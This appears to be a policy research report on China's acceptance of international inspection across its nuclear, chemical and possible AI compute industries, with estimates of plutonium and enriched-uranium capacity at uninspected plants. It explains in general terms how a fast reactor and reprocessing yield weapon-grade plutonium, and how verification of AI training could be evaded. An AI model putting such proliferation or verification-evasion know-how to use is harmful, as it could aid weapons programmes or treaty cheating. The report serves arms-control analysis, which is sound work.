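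Advocates of wider safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states rely mainly on the complaint about unequal burdens that Japan and Western European states raised in 1967. They also argue that wider safeguards would make it harder for governments to portray the new rules as a burden imposed on the weak. Uribe and colleagues, writing from an American weapons laboratory, similarly argue that the more fully the nuclear-weapon states submit to the system, the better they demonstrate that it is important and practical.

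In reports to the treaty's review conference, France says that Euratom inspects all French facilities that hold civil nuclear material, and that the IAEA also inspects some of France's most sensitive plants. Britain says in its reports that all its enrichment and reprocessing takes place under international safeguards. The US Congress has gone further and described American civil nuclear activities as open to the same IAEA inspections as those of non-nuclear-weapon states. The text of the American protocol does allow this, apart from the security exclusion, but in 2022 the IAEA applied regular safeguards at only one American facility.

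In its April 2026 report, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that nuclear-weapon states should increase transparency voluntarily and step by step, according to their own circumstances. It also says that verification of nuclear disarmament should not develop separately from specific treaties. Both statements imply that China would resist a general duty to open its industry, though neither is about civilian safeguards. China might find inspection easier to accept under a treaty that also bound the other nuclear powers. In the same report, the ministry supports an "effectively verifiable" treaty to ban the production of nuclear material for weapons, which would almost certainly require inspections at Chinese enrichment and reprocessing plants.

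Russia raised the most practical objection during the talks on the model protocol. It said that including the nuclear-weapon states was unrealistic because they had so many facilities to monitor. The formulas in China's 1988 agreement allow a rough test of this claim. Full inspection of China's 59 operating power reactors could take at most:

*59 × 50 = 2,950 inspector-days a year*

That is about ten inspector-years, which the IAEA could probably manage with a moderate budget increase. Each enrichment or plutonium plant would cost far more to inspect. The largest task might come at the beginning, when inspectors would have to establish how much civilian material China had accumulated over several decades.

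The expense of full safeguards would be hard to justify as long as China could withdraw material by giving notice. Full safeguards would therefore need to cover more plants and end China's right to withdraw civilian material for weapons. China could keep its existing weapons programme but could no longer use its power industry as a reserve of weapons material. This would be a much larger concession than adding another 30 reactors to its list, and none of the five nuclear-weapon states has offered it for its whole civilian industry.

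## Which civilian plants and materials remain outside inspection?

The IAEA does not inspect most of the civilian plants in China that could help make weapons material. The exception is the Russian-supplied enrichment plant in Shaanxi, where it applies safeguards. Inspectors do not visit the enrichment plants that use Chinese centrifuges, the two fast reactors at Xiapu in Fujian province, or the reprocessing plants in Gansu province, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

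China does not seem to have offered these plants either. When its Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the 30 offered facilities in April 2026, it mentioned one enrichment plant but no fast reactor or reprocessing plant. The ministry introduced its list with "including", so the list may be incomplete.

| Part of the fuel cycle | Location | In the ministry's description? | Selected in 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
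| Enrichment with Russian centrifuges | Hanzhong, Shaanxi | Yes | Yes |
| Enrichment with Chinese centrifuges | Hanzhong, Lanzhou and Emeishan | No | No |
| Fast reactors | Xiapu, Fujian | No | No |
| Reprocessing | Jiuquan and Jinta, Gansu | No | No |
| Plutonium fuel production | Jinta, Gansu | Unclear, as it mentions one fuel production line without naming it | No |

### Enrichment plants with Chinese centrifuges

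Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, uses satellite images to follow the growth of China's enrichment industry. Zhang (2026) estimates its capacity in separative work units, the standard measure of how much enrichment a plant can do. He puts Lanzhou at about 4.4 million units a year, Emeishan at 4 million and Hanzhong at 2.6 million. The three Russian-supplied plants at Hanzhong account for 1 million. Even if safeguards cover all three, inspectors see only a small part of the total:

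*1 ÷ (4.4 + 4 + 2.6) = about 9%*

China has built another large plant at each site, and Zhang expects all three to start as early as late 2026. They would raise the total to between 15.5 and 17 million units and reduce the Russian plants' share to about 6%.

China's need for reactor fuel explains most of this growth. The government plans to have 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2030, and Zhang assumes that each gigawatt requires about 0.13 million units a year, which comes to 14.3 million.

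But a small part of this capacity would be enough for a weapons programme. Making a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 200 units. A plant rated at 1.5 million units could therefore use 1% of its capacity to make about 75 kg a year, enough for two or three weapons. There is no public evidence that China makes such uranium at its civilian plants, but no international inspectors are there to check.

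### How a fast reactor and a reprocessing plant can make weapons plutonium

Every uranium-fuelled reactor makes plutonium. When an atom of uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorbs a neutron, it turns within days into plutonium-239, which works well in weapons. In an ordinary power reactor the fuel stays in place for years, and some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Plutonium-240 is a problem for weapon designers because it spontaneously gives off neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early. Weapon-grade plutonium contains less than 6% plutonium-240.

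A fast reactor can make much purer plutonium:

1. The fuel in the core releases more neutrons than the chain reaction needs.
2. A "blanket" of natural or depleted uranium around the core absorbs the surplus, and part of its uranium-238 becomes plutonium-239.
3. The operator takes the blanket out before much plutonium-240 has formed.
4. A reprocessing plant dissolves the blanket and separates the plutonium chemically.

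Without the last step, the plutonium stays in the radioactive fuel. If a reprocessing plant handles only ordinary power-reactor fuel, the plutonium it extracts contains too much plutonium-240 to be weapon-grade. China could in theory use this plutonium in weapons, but would probably have to change its designs and accept lower reliability. Analysts therefore worry about the combination of the two plants.

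The two CFR-600 reactors at Xiapu are each designed to generate 600 megawatts of electricity. Zhang (2023), in *China started operation of its first CFR-600 breeder reactor*, reported that the first was running at low power by mid-2023. It later joined the grid and passed a week-long test at full power, according to Chinese sources that Zhang cites. He thinks the second probably began trial operation in autumn 2026, though China has not announced it. VERTIC, a British verification group, analysed heat images that fit this. But the two reactors discharge their cooling water at the same place, so the water's temperature cannot show which of them is running, though an inspector at the site could find out in minutes.

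### How much plutonium could the reactors make?

China has not published how much plutonium the blankets will produce. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, in *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*, estimate 130 to 165 kg a year for each reactor. They work at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. Their upper figure comes from Superphénix, a French fast reactor about twice as powerful, whose designers expected 330 kg a year:

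*330 kg ÷ 2 = 165 kg*

The lower figure comes from scaling up Monju, a smaller Japanese reactor. Both figures assume that the CFR-600 has a similar blanket and runs as expected at full power. These assumptions are generous, since neither Superphénix nor Monju ran for long at full power.

At these rates, one reactor would make between 16 and 20 significant quantities of plutonium a year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, puts China's military plutonium at about 3 tonnes in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). Two reactors making a combined 300 kg a year would produce that much in ten years.

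China could stretch the output further by mixing it with less pure plutonium. Suppose the blanket yields 100 kg of plutonium that is 97% plutonium-239, and China adds 75 kg that is 90% plutonium-239:

*(100 × 0.97 + 75 × 0.90) ÷ 175 = 94%*

The result is 175 kg of weapon-grade plutonium. The extra 75 kg would need a source, and plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel is usually well below 90% plutonium-239.

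Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives a much higher estimate. It says that plutonium from civilian plants could supply about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s, "if political risks are disregarded". Two CFR-600s could support 200 warheads a year only if each warhead used about 1.5 kg of plutonium, so the foundation probably also counts plutonium from other sources. The political risks it disregards may be China's main reason not to use civilian plutonium for warheads.

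Reprocessing capacity could be a bottleneck. Albright and colleagues estimate that the part of the blanket around the sides of one reactor holds more than 30 tonnes of uranium oxide, which the operator would normally replace every year. China's existing plant at Jiuquan can process 50 tonnes a year, enough for one reactor but not two, so handling both would require one of the larger plants in Gansu. Asia Business Daily's *China Expected to Gain Capability to Deploy 2,000 Nuclear Warheads by 2035* describes two under construction since 2015, and Zhang reported in December 2024 that work had begun on a third.

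The Jiuquan plant shares a site with Plant 404, where China used to make plutonium for weapons. In 1987 Vice Premier Li Peng announced a plan to stop military reprocessing there and build a civilian plant, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. This history means that people with relevant experience, as well as relevant facilities, are close by, but it does not show that the civilian plant now serves the military.

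### The civilian case for the programme

China says the reactors are civilian and that it needs them to become carbon neutral. In the long term, it plans to extract plutonium from used fuel and burn it in fast reactors, which would get far more energy from each tonne of uranium. The new plants in Gansu fit this plan. One of them, at Jinta, is designed to make 20 tonnes a year of mixed-oxide fuel, which combines plutonium with uranium. Zhang says China had completed the plant by November 2024.

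This plan requires a great deal of plutonium. Albright and colleagues estimate that a CFR-600 core would hold about 12 tonnes of mixed-oxide fuel, of which 20 to 30% would be plutonium, and that the operator would replace about a quarter of it each year:

*first core: 12 tonnes × 20–30% = 2.4 to 3.6 tonnes of plutonium*

*each year after that: 0.6 to 0.9 tonnes*

A government that wanted to run two such reactors on plutonium would have to build reprocessing plants even if it had no interest in weapons. The existence of the plants in Gansu is therefore poor evidence of a military purpose.

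The timetable weakens the case that the plutonium is for civilian use. China does not expect to use plutonium fuel regularly until the mid-2030s, and for now the first reactor runs on highly enriched uranium from Russia. Its blanket can therefore make plutonium that its core does not yet need. China could be stockpiling that plutonium for future fuel, but outsiders can't check whether it is.

### Why American officials and independent analysts are worried

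The US Department of Defense expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear weapons by 2030 and thinks China will probably need new plutonium for them this decade. The department also reported in 2023 that China had described the CFR-600 reactor as a "national defense investment project", subject to the rules for military nuclear facilities. Albright and colleagues say this directly contradicts China's claim that the reactor is civilian.

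The label is a reason for suspicion, but it may partly reflect how China organises its nuclear industry. The defence-industry agency that approves safeguarded imports could plausibly also oversee a civilian reactor.

Whether China needs new plutonium is also uncertain. It depends on how much China made before it stopped around 1990, how much it puts in each weapon, and how many weapons it wants. Albright and colleagues tested several combinations and concluded only that China would probably need a new source for an arsenal of more than 1,000 weapons. They say an old military reactor at Guangyuan in Sichuan province could be an alternative to Xiapu, making 160 to 200 kg of plutonium a year if China restarted it. Heat in satellite images suggests that the reactor may have run in the past decade, though they call this highly uncertain. China could also resume making highly enriched uranium for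 weapons. Inspectors at Xiapu could therefore show that the fast reactors' plutonium remained in civilian use, but not that China had stopped making weapons material.

Using the Xiapu plutonium in weapons would not violate the NPT or the 1988 safeguards agreement, but it would break a 2018 agreement with Russia on the first CFR-600. In that agreement, China promised not to use Russian materials or technology, or anything produced with them, for weapons or "any military purpose".

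Albright and colleagues doubt that this promise is enough. The agreement refers to a single demonstration reactor, so it may not cover the second. China's agreement with the United States requires the two countries to exchange information every year about the material that American exports help to produce, and limits where China may store the resulting plutonium. The Russian agreement has much weaker checks. Russia might not notice a violation, and if it did, it might not object, because it now depends on China for trade during its war in Ukraine.

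The second reactor may be more restricted than feared. An industry source told Zhang that it also uses Russian fuel, although no public report confirms a delivery. If the source is right, Russia could claim a say over the plutonium from both reactors for as long as China needs that fuel, though Russia's leverage will shrink as China starts to make its own fuel. At Shaanxi, by contrast, Russia can rely on IAEA inspections as well as Chinese assurances.

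### What China declared about its civilian plutonium

China used to publish one figure that would have helped outsiders judge the programme. In December 1997 it and eight other countries told the IAEA that they would follow common guidelines on civilian plutonium. The IAEA circulated the text as INFCIRC/549, IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998). The guidelines ask each government to publish:

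- occasional statements of its plans for nuclear power and plutonium;
- an annual figure for its civilian plutonium outside used fuel, such as separated plutonium in a store or in fresh fuel;
- an annual estimate of the plutonium in its used civilian fuel.

China promised only the first two. It also made a narrower promise about inspection than the Western nuclear-weapon states. Britain, France and the United States said they would submit all plutonium in peaceful use to international safeguards, although Britain and France could meet this promise through Euratom instead of the IAEA. China and Russia promised to submit only plutonium that they moved from military to peaceful use. China's promise would not cover plutonium that a plant in Gansu separated from the fuel of a civilian power station.

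China sent its first plutonium declaration in February 1998 and continued for almost twenty years, though not always on time. According to the IAEA's list of declarations, China reported its holdings for 2008 and 2009 together in December 2010. The last declaration listed, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017), is dated 18 September 2017 and covers holdings at the end of 2016. This is why some accounts say China stopped reporting in 2016 and others say 2017.

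China's final figure was 40.9 kg, about five significant quantities. It was tiny beside the holdings of the other large owners, as the figures in IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) show:

| Country | Civilian plutonium declared | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 116.8 tonnes | End of 2024 |
| France | 99.25 tonnes | End of 2024 |
| Russia | 66.1 tonnes | End of 2024 |
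| United States | 49.4 tonnes, mostly surplus from the weapons programme | End of 2024 |
| Japan | 44.4 tonnes | End of 2024 |
| China | 0.04 tonnes | End of 2016 |

By 2 March 2026 China had not submitted any of its reports for 2017 to 2024. In June IPFM still described China as having stopped reporting, and no new declaration had come to light by late 2026.

In its April 2026 report, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for transparency to be voluntary and suited to each country. It argues that disclosing sensitive information can harm security and that China is as transparent as its national security allows. These statements concern nuclear transparency in general, and the ministry does not mention the plutonium declarations in the report's passages on transparency and safeguards. As an example of openness, it describes taking diplomats from nearly 20 countries to the 816 plant in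 Chongqing in March 2026. China had abandoned that plant before finishing it, so the diplomats learned nothing about current production from the visit.

### What the missing declarations show

Albright and colleagues argue that if the plutonium were really for energy, China would readily disclose it. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because the declarations take little effort and China had made them for years. But governments also withhold harmless information, sometimes to keep rivals unsure of their capabilities.

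A declaration can also be missing for ordinary reasons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in its 2025 yearbook that Britain and the United States had not submitted their figures for 2023 by March 2025. Britain had sent its report in September 2024, but the IAEA did not publish it until June 2025, according to an update to IPFM's *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025). The United States did skip its report, then included some of the missing figures in the next one. Such delays cannot explain eight missing years, so China has almost certainly chosen to stop reporting.

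The timing does not point clearly to diversion. When China sent its last declaration in September 2017, it was only starting to build the first CFR-600, which did not run until 2023, so there was no blanket plutonium to hide. China may have stopped because it expected to have something to hide later, or because it did not want to publish the size of a growing stock that other governments would find alarming even if it were civilian.

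The declarations would also have missed much of what worries analysts. Plutonium in a used blanket does not count towards the annual figure until a plant separates it, and China never promised to estimate the plutonium in used fuel. If the government assigned a blanket to the military before reprocessing, its plutonium might never appear in the declarations. Under the guidelines, the IAEA circulates governments' figures unaudited and unchanged. Only about 146 of the 379 tonnes of plutonium that countries declared for the end of 2024 were under IAEA or Euratom safeguards.

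China's silence therefore shows that it has become less open about civilian plutonium, but not that it has moved any to weapons. New declarations would still be useful, because analysts could compare them with the expected output of the plants in Gansu and the fuel that the reactors use. Other governments could then ask China to explain any large discrepancy.

Inspection would be much better evidence than declarations, and its cost is probably not the main obstacle. Under the formula in the 1988 agreement, a reprocessing plant that produced a tonne of plutonium a year would have a ceiling of:

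*30 × √1,000 = about 950 inspector-days a year*

The two fast reactors would add at most 100. The total is the work of three or four full-time inspectors, although reprocessing plants also need expensive instruments. But China would first have to offer the plants for inspection, and it would keep its right to withdraw the plutonium.

### What changed in 2026

China's Atomic Energy Law took effect on 15 January 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the law commits the country to its treaty obligations, prohibits nuclear proliferation, and requires strict control over exports of sensitive items and material that could be used in nuclear explosives. The ministry mentions no provision that opens more plants to the IAEA or requires China to publish its plutonium holdings.

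According to the ministry, the law requires that imported nuclear items be used peacefully, which could matter at Xiapu. The requirement supports China's promise to Russia, and an official who wanted to use the first reactor's plutonium in weapons might have to get around it. But Chinese authorities would interpret and enforce the law, so it gives foreigners no new way to check.

The 2026 NPT review conference does not seem to have changed anything for these plants either. China did not offer to list the fast reactors or reprocessing plants in its report to the conference, and a review conference cannot amend China's safeguards agreement.

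## Has China accepted wider inspection of its chemical industry?

China accepts much more inspection of its chemical industry than of its nuclear industry. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) made 33 industry inspections in China in each of the three years to 2025, at sites China did not choose. The OPCW verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all 193 members. The convention is the closest test of how China behaves when inspection of an industry with civilian and military uses is compulsory and every country has the same duties.

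China signed the Convention in 1993, and its legislature approved ratification in 1996. But China did not deposit its ratification until 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty took effect. The United States ratified on the same day, according to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024), so China may have been waiting to see whether the Americans would accept the same duties. China also had a commercial reason to join, because members may not trade the more dangerous listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

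### How a plant comes under inspection

The Convention groups chemicals into three lists, called schedules, based on how useful each chemical is for weapons and how much industry needs it. A fourth category covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals and might be able to make weapons materials. The table uses figures from the OPCW (2025).

| Type of facility | What it handles | Facilities open to inspection worldwide, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
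|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents such as sarin, with little or no peaceful use | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Possible weapons ingredients with some civilian uses | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Possible weapons ingredients that industry uses in large amounts | 374 | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 |

The treaty sets the quantities above which a government must declare a plant, so a government may not leave one out to avoid inspection. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a Schedule 2 chemical used in inks that can also be turned into mustard gas. A government must declare a site where a plant makes or uses more than one tonne of it a year, and the OPCW may inspect the site if the amount exceeds ten tonnes. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes.

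The OPCW then chooses Schedule 2 sites by assessing the risk at each one, and Schedule 3 and other sites largely at random, with weights that spread inspections across countries. It must give at least 48 hours' notice before inspecting a Schedule 2 site, and 120 hours for Schedule 3 and other sites. Inspectors compare the plant and its records with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They rarely take samples, and did so in only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024.

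### Challenge inspections and managed access

Any member can also ask the OPCW to inspect a place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host cannot refuse such a challenge inspection. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a request fails only if three-quarters of the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing board, vote against it, which means 31 of its 41 members. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands, but the host can then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site's perimeter.

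The host can protect secrets through managed access. It may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also ask inspectors to choose only some of the buildings to inspect. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. Unlike China's nuclear Additional Protocol, the Convention commits the country to admit inspectors to undeclared places on these terms.

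Nobody has tested this commitment, in China or elsewhere. By October 2025 no member had ever requested a challenge inspection.

China has been wary of challenge inspections. In its *Position Paper* (2003) for a review of the Chemical Weapons Convention, China called them an important part of the system that could deter violations. But it wanted any state that abused the right to request one to bear the "political, legal and economic consequences". It preferred that governments first try to settle doubts through consultation, without compromising state security and confidentiality. Penalties for abuse might discourage frivolous requests, but they could also deter a government with honest suspicions, since it could not be sure that inspectors would find proof.

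China has written about business secrets mainly in terms of the burden on companies. In a paper on industry verification, China (2023) asked for simpler procedures, less discretion for inspectors in judging their findings, and a better way to settle disagreements, so that inspections would disrupt production less.

### What China has declared and how often inspectors have come

China declared 1,450 plant sites for 2022, of which 1,390 were large enough for inspection. These made up about 28% of the world total, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation* (2023).

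The total number of inspections that the Chinese government often cites includes visits to places where Japan abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War. The table separates these visits from other inspections where Chinese sources give enough detail.

| Date | All OPCW inspections in China | Industry | Abandoned weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 260 | Not given | Not given |
| End of 2015 | 429 | 329 | 100 |
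| April 2023 | 621 | 475 | 146 |
| End of 2024 | 701 | 508 or more | 193 or fewer |
| July 2025 | More than 726 | Not given | Not given |

The figure of 508 comes from China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper, and covers "civilian industrial facilities". It is lower than other Chinese figures imply. China had received 466 industry inspections by the end of 2022. In China's *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation During the General Debate* (2025), its delegation said that 33 a year had followed:

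*466 + 33 + 33 = 532 by the end of 2024*

The white paper probably leaves out the 24 or so inspections of Schedule 1 facilities, about one a year, because China's main Schedule 1 facility is military. It belongs to the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of the Academy of Military Sciences. The OPCW made a technical visit there in June 2019.

Inspections at abandoned-weapons sites are poor evidence that China accepts scrutiny of itself. Japan has to pay for destroying these weapons, and OPCW inspectors check Japan's progress. By the end of 2024, Japan had destroyed 118,620 of the roughly 153,700 items found in China, after missing four deadlines. China regularly asks for more verification at these sites, most recently in its 2026 statement to the OPCW Executive Council.

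China says that even without them, it has received more inspections than any other member. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, records that China received its 500th industry inspection in 2024. But China received only about a sixth of the world's industry inspections that year, although it had more than a quarter of the sites. A Chinese site therefore had roughly a 2.4% chance of being inspected, compared with about 4.5% for a site elsewhere.

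The treaty itself explains much of this gap. It limits the combined number of inspections that a country receives each year at Schedule 3 and other sites to three plus 5% of those sites, or 20, whichever is lower. For a country with 1,000 such sites, the first formula gives:

*3 + (5% × 1,000) = 53*

The limit of 20 therefore applies to China. In 2016 inspectors made seven visits to Schedule 3 sites there and 13 to other sites, for a total of 20. China is receiving about as many of these inspections as the rules allow, so its lower rate is not a sign of obstruction.

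The pandemic interrupted inspections more in China than in most places. China received 75 industry inspections from 2018 to 2022, including 15 in 2022 under a temporary arrangement with the OPCW. The other 60 are about what China would normally receive in two years, so inspectors probably made few or no industry visits there in 2020 and 2021, when the OPCW still managed about 80 a year worldwide. China later set up five temporary points of entry and admitted teams during public holidays to help clear the backlog. These steps suggest that the government wanted inspections to resume, but the earlier gap suggests that it could suspend compulsory inspections for two years by controlling its borders.

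### Laws and offices for hosting inspectors

China began preparing before the treaty took effect. It issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, a list of the chemicals in 1996 and detailed rules in 1997, and has since updated all three. In 2001 it amended its criminal law to punish people who illegally make, transport or store toxic substances that endanger the public.

An inter-ministerial meeting of 17 government bodies coordinates how China receives inspectors. An office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles the daily work, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Provinces have their own offices, as do some cities and counties with large chemical industries. Companies submit data through an online system, and the government gives them guidance on inspections.

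China also compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 organic chemicals to help companies decide what to declare. It checked the entries with the OPCW and published the catalogue in 2019. The catalogue is useful because honest companies often get declarations wrong. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, and after 108 of them it recommended that governments add information to their declarations.

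China's delegation said in November 2025 that more than 500 industry inspections had not produced "a single issue requiring further attention". That would be an unusually good record. Eleven of the 200 inspections worldwide in 2024 led to such an issue, and at that rate 500 inspections would produce about 27. Careful preparation could explain China's result, but outsiders cannot confirm the result because the OPCW does not publish results by country. Even a clean inspection shows only that the declared site looked as it should.

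### What China wants the OPCW to change

China supports routine inspections but would like fewer at low-risk plants. In its *Position Paper* (2008) on verification, it argued that "other chemical production facilities" pose the lowest risk and that the number of inspections should reflect this. The argument suits China because these plants make up most of the world's inspectable sites. It is also reasonable, since most of these plants make ordinary products.

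In 2023 China asked for less frequent inspections of plants that handle one group of Schedule 2 chemicals. Demand for these chemicals had grown as manufacturers replaced older flame retardants, and the plants accounted for 60 to 70% of all declared Schedule 2 facilities. China also proposed that the OPCW treat some sites as uninspected if their first inspection was long ago, which would send more inspectors to countries whose sites the OPCW visited early. China already seems to be at its limit of 20 random inspections, so it could receive fewer under this proposal but no more than it does now under the current rules.

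China objects more strongly when other members expand the OPCW's powers by majority vote. In 2018 it voted against a decision that led the OPCW to set up a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. It argues that the Convention does not authorise such a team. It then voted against the OPCW's budget for five years running because the budget paid for this work. Yet China kept funding the organisation. Its share of members' contributions rose from 0.8% in 1997 to about 15% in 2023, and China (2025) put it at over 20%.

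### American doubts about China's compliance

The United States has questioned China's compliance mainly on matters that routine industry inspections do not settle. In 2010 the State Department said it could not confirm that China had fully declared its past chemical weapons work, including what it had produced and whether it had transferred agents to another country. *China Chemical Overview*, by NTI, an American research group on weapons of mass destruction, notes that the department also cited a spill of nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical, at a Chinese pharmaceutical factory.

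The U.S. State Department (2018) named Iran, Russia and Syria, but not China, as examples of members it had not certified as compliant. But according to The Statesman, an Indian newspaper, the Defence Department has said the United States could not certify China's compliance because of Chinese research on toxins and pharmaceutical-based agents, which are drugs that could be used to incapacitate or kill people. Some of the research took place at military medical institutions.

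China generally answers that every inspection has confirmed its compliance. It has also told the OPCW that it destroyed its former chemical weapon facilities, according to CGTN's *China, a firm supporter of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Neither point addresses the Defence Department's concerns, because many drugs and toxins of this kind are not on the schedules, and a laboratory can study them in amounts far too small to require a declaration.

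A challenge inspection would be the obvious way to investigate, but the United States has not asked for one. It may lack evidence about a particular site, or have evidence but be unwilling to reveal how it got it. It may also expect China to respond with a request of its own. The suspicions could therefore be well founded even though the United States has not requested an inspection and China has a good record at chemical factories.

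### How the chemical case differs from the nuclear one

| | Chemical industry | Civilian nuclear industry |
|---|---|---|
| Is inspection compulsory for China? | Yes, as for every member | No, China volunteers |
| What puts a plant on the list? | Quantities set by treaty | China's decision |
| Can China take an operating plant off? | Not while it exceeds the threshold | Yes, by notice |
| Sites open to selection | 1,390 | 30 |
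| Inspection in 2024 | 33 industry inspections | Safeguards at two facilities |
| Can inspectors go to undeclared sites? | Yes, through a challenge inspection | Only if China agrees |

China could leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. But it would have to leave the whole treaty publicly and would lose access to trade in some chemicals, whereas it can withdraw uranium from a selected nuclear plant with one confidential letter.

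The military stakes are also much lower. China declared no chemical weapons stockpile when it joined, and its nuclear weapons already deter attack. Inspecting a pesticide factory does not reveal where China keeps its missiles or how much plutonium it has. China could therefore give up chemical weapons and open its factories to inspectors without weakening its main deterrent.

This makes it difficult to tell why China accepted more inspection in the chemical case. Equal treatment may have mattered, since China had long complained about unequal arms control, but the lower stakes and the benefits of trade could also explain it. Lower stakes may be only part of the explanation, because China let the OPCW into a military facility at the Institute of Chemical Defence that was more sensitive than an ordinary factory. However, the Convention requires this of any country with such a facility, and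 China had already declared this one.

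## Would China accept inspectors in AI data centres?

China has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its AI data centres, and it would probably refuse if no other country had to admit them. It might accept some inspection under a treaty that placed the same duties on the United States and protected Chinese companies' secrets. No such treaty exists, and researchers are still developing the methods that inspectors would need.

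### What inspectors would check

An AI model acquires its abilities through training, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Running the finished model is called "inference". An international agreement might ban training runs above a certain size, or require developers to test powerful models before releasing them. To check compliance with either rule, inspectors would need to know how many chips a country has, where they are and what they are doing.

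Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into four checks. Suppose a Chinese company declares a data centre with 20,000 chips and says that it used them only for inference last month. Inspectors would have to establish that:

- the company really did the inference it declared;
- the models and data it used complied with the rules;
- the chips did no other large-scale work;
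- China has no large data centres that it has failed to declare.

A government would need to defeat only the weakest of these checks to cheat. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research institute RAND, adapted their framework from one the IAEA uses. They consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, because checking smaller ones would be more intrusive and require more precise methods.

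The check for other work resembles nuclear accounting. Inspectors would compare the computing that the chips could have done with the computing that the company declared:

*20,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 14.4 million chip-hours*

If the company declared 13.5 million chip-hours of inference and 0.5 million of idle time, 0.4 million would be unaccounted for, enough to run about 560 chips for the month. The gap might be a measurement error, and it is too small for the projects that Baker and colleagues have in mind. But the same gap at each of ten sites would be enough to run more than 5,000 chips.

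Counting the chips is probably the easiest part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests jointly monitoring the entrances through which chips enter and leave, and rates this as highly feasible within two years. Inspectors could also install cameras inside to make sure nobody adds, removes or alters chips.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One approach is to measure their electric current, which follows different patterns in training and inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test on a single Nvidia chip. A sensor attached to the chip's power supply recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A program learned these patterns and raised an alarm when the current departed from them. The program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of inference,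 typically within about three seconds.

The method depends on an honest baseline. When the baseline included a small amount of training, the program could later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. The experiment also used a small model and did not test an operator who kept adapting to fool the detector. The laboratory result is promising, but a building with 20,000 chips would be a much harder test.

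Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared work. The company would keep records of a training run, and inspectors would rerun a sample on computers that both sides trusted. If the results matched, the records would probably be genuine. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) traces this idea to a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposed checking the data that enters and leaves a data centre, so that inspectors would not have to monitor each machine.

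The chips themselves could record what they do. Some Nvidia chips already have a secure area that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. In principle, a company could use it to prove facts about its work without revealing the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this use needs more research. It cites an earlier assessment that inspectors could not yet use this method to check work in detail without seeing the customer's code or data.

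Baker and colleagues think governments could get some assurance sooner from interviews, whistleblowers and their own intelligence agencies. Whistleblowing would probably work less well in China, where an engineer who reported a violation to foreigners could face prosecution. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified with the technical methods, but they expect that governments could evade checks based on chips or external sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

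### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

The comparison is strongest for physical inputs. A country needs uranium or plutonium to make a nuclear weapon, and it needs large numbers of advanced chips to train the most capable AI models. Both depend on industries with few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory these processors need. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, much as the IAEA follows nuclear material from plant to plant.

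The comparison with nuclear safeguards becomes weaker once the chips are installed. Inspectors can tell from a sample of uranium how far a plant has enriched it, and uranium enriched to 90% has few civilian uses. But a chip looks the same whether it is training a banned model or answering a customer's question, so inspectors could find every chip where the company said it was and still know little about what the chips had been used for.

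Computing also leaves no stock to measure later. An inspector who arrives six months late can still weigh a container of plutonium, but can't measure the computing a chip did six months ago. Someone has to record the work when it happens, and inspectors have to trust the record. This is a reason to prefer permanent sensors over occasional visits.

Model weights are also much easier to hide than plutonium because they can be copied onto storage devices and used elsewhere. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the arguments that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the public release of weights has no close nuclear parallel. Controls on chips could not reverse such a release.

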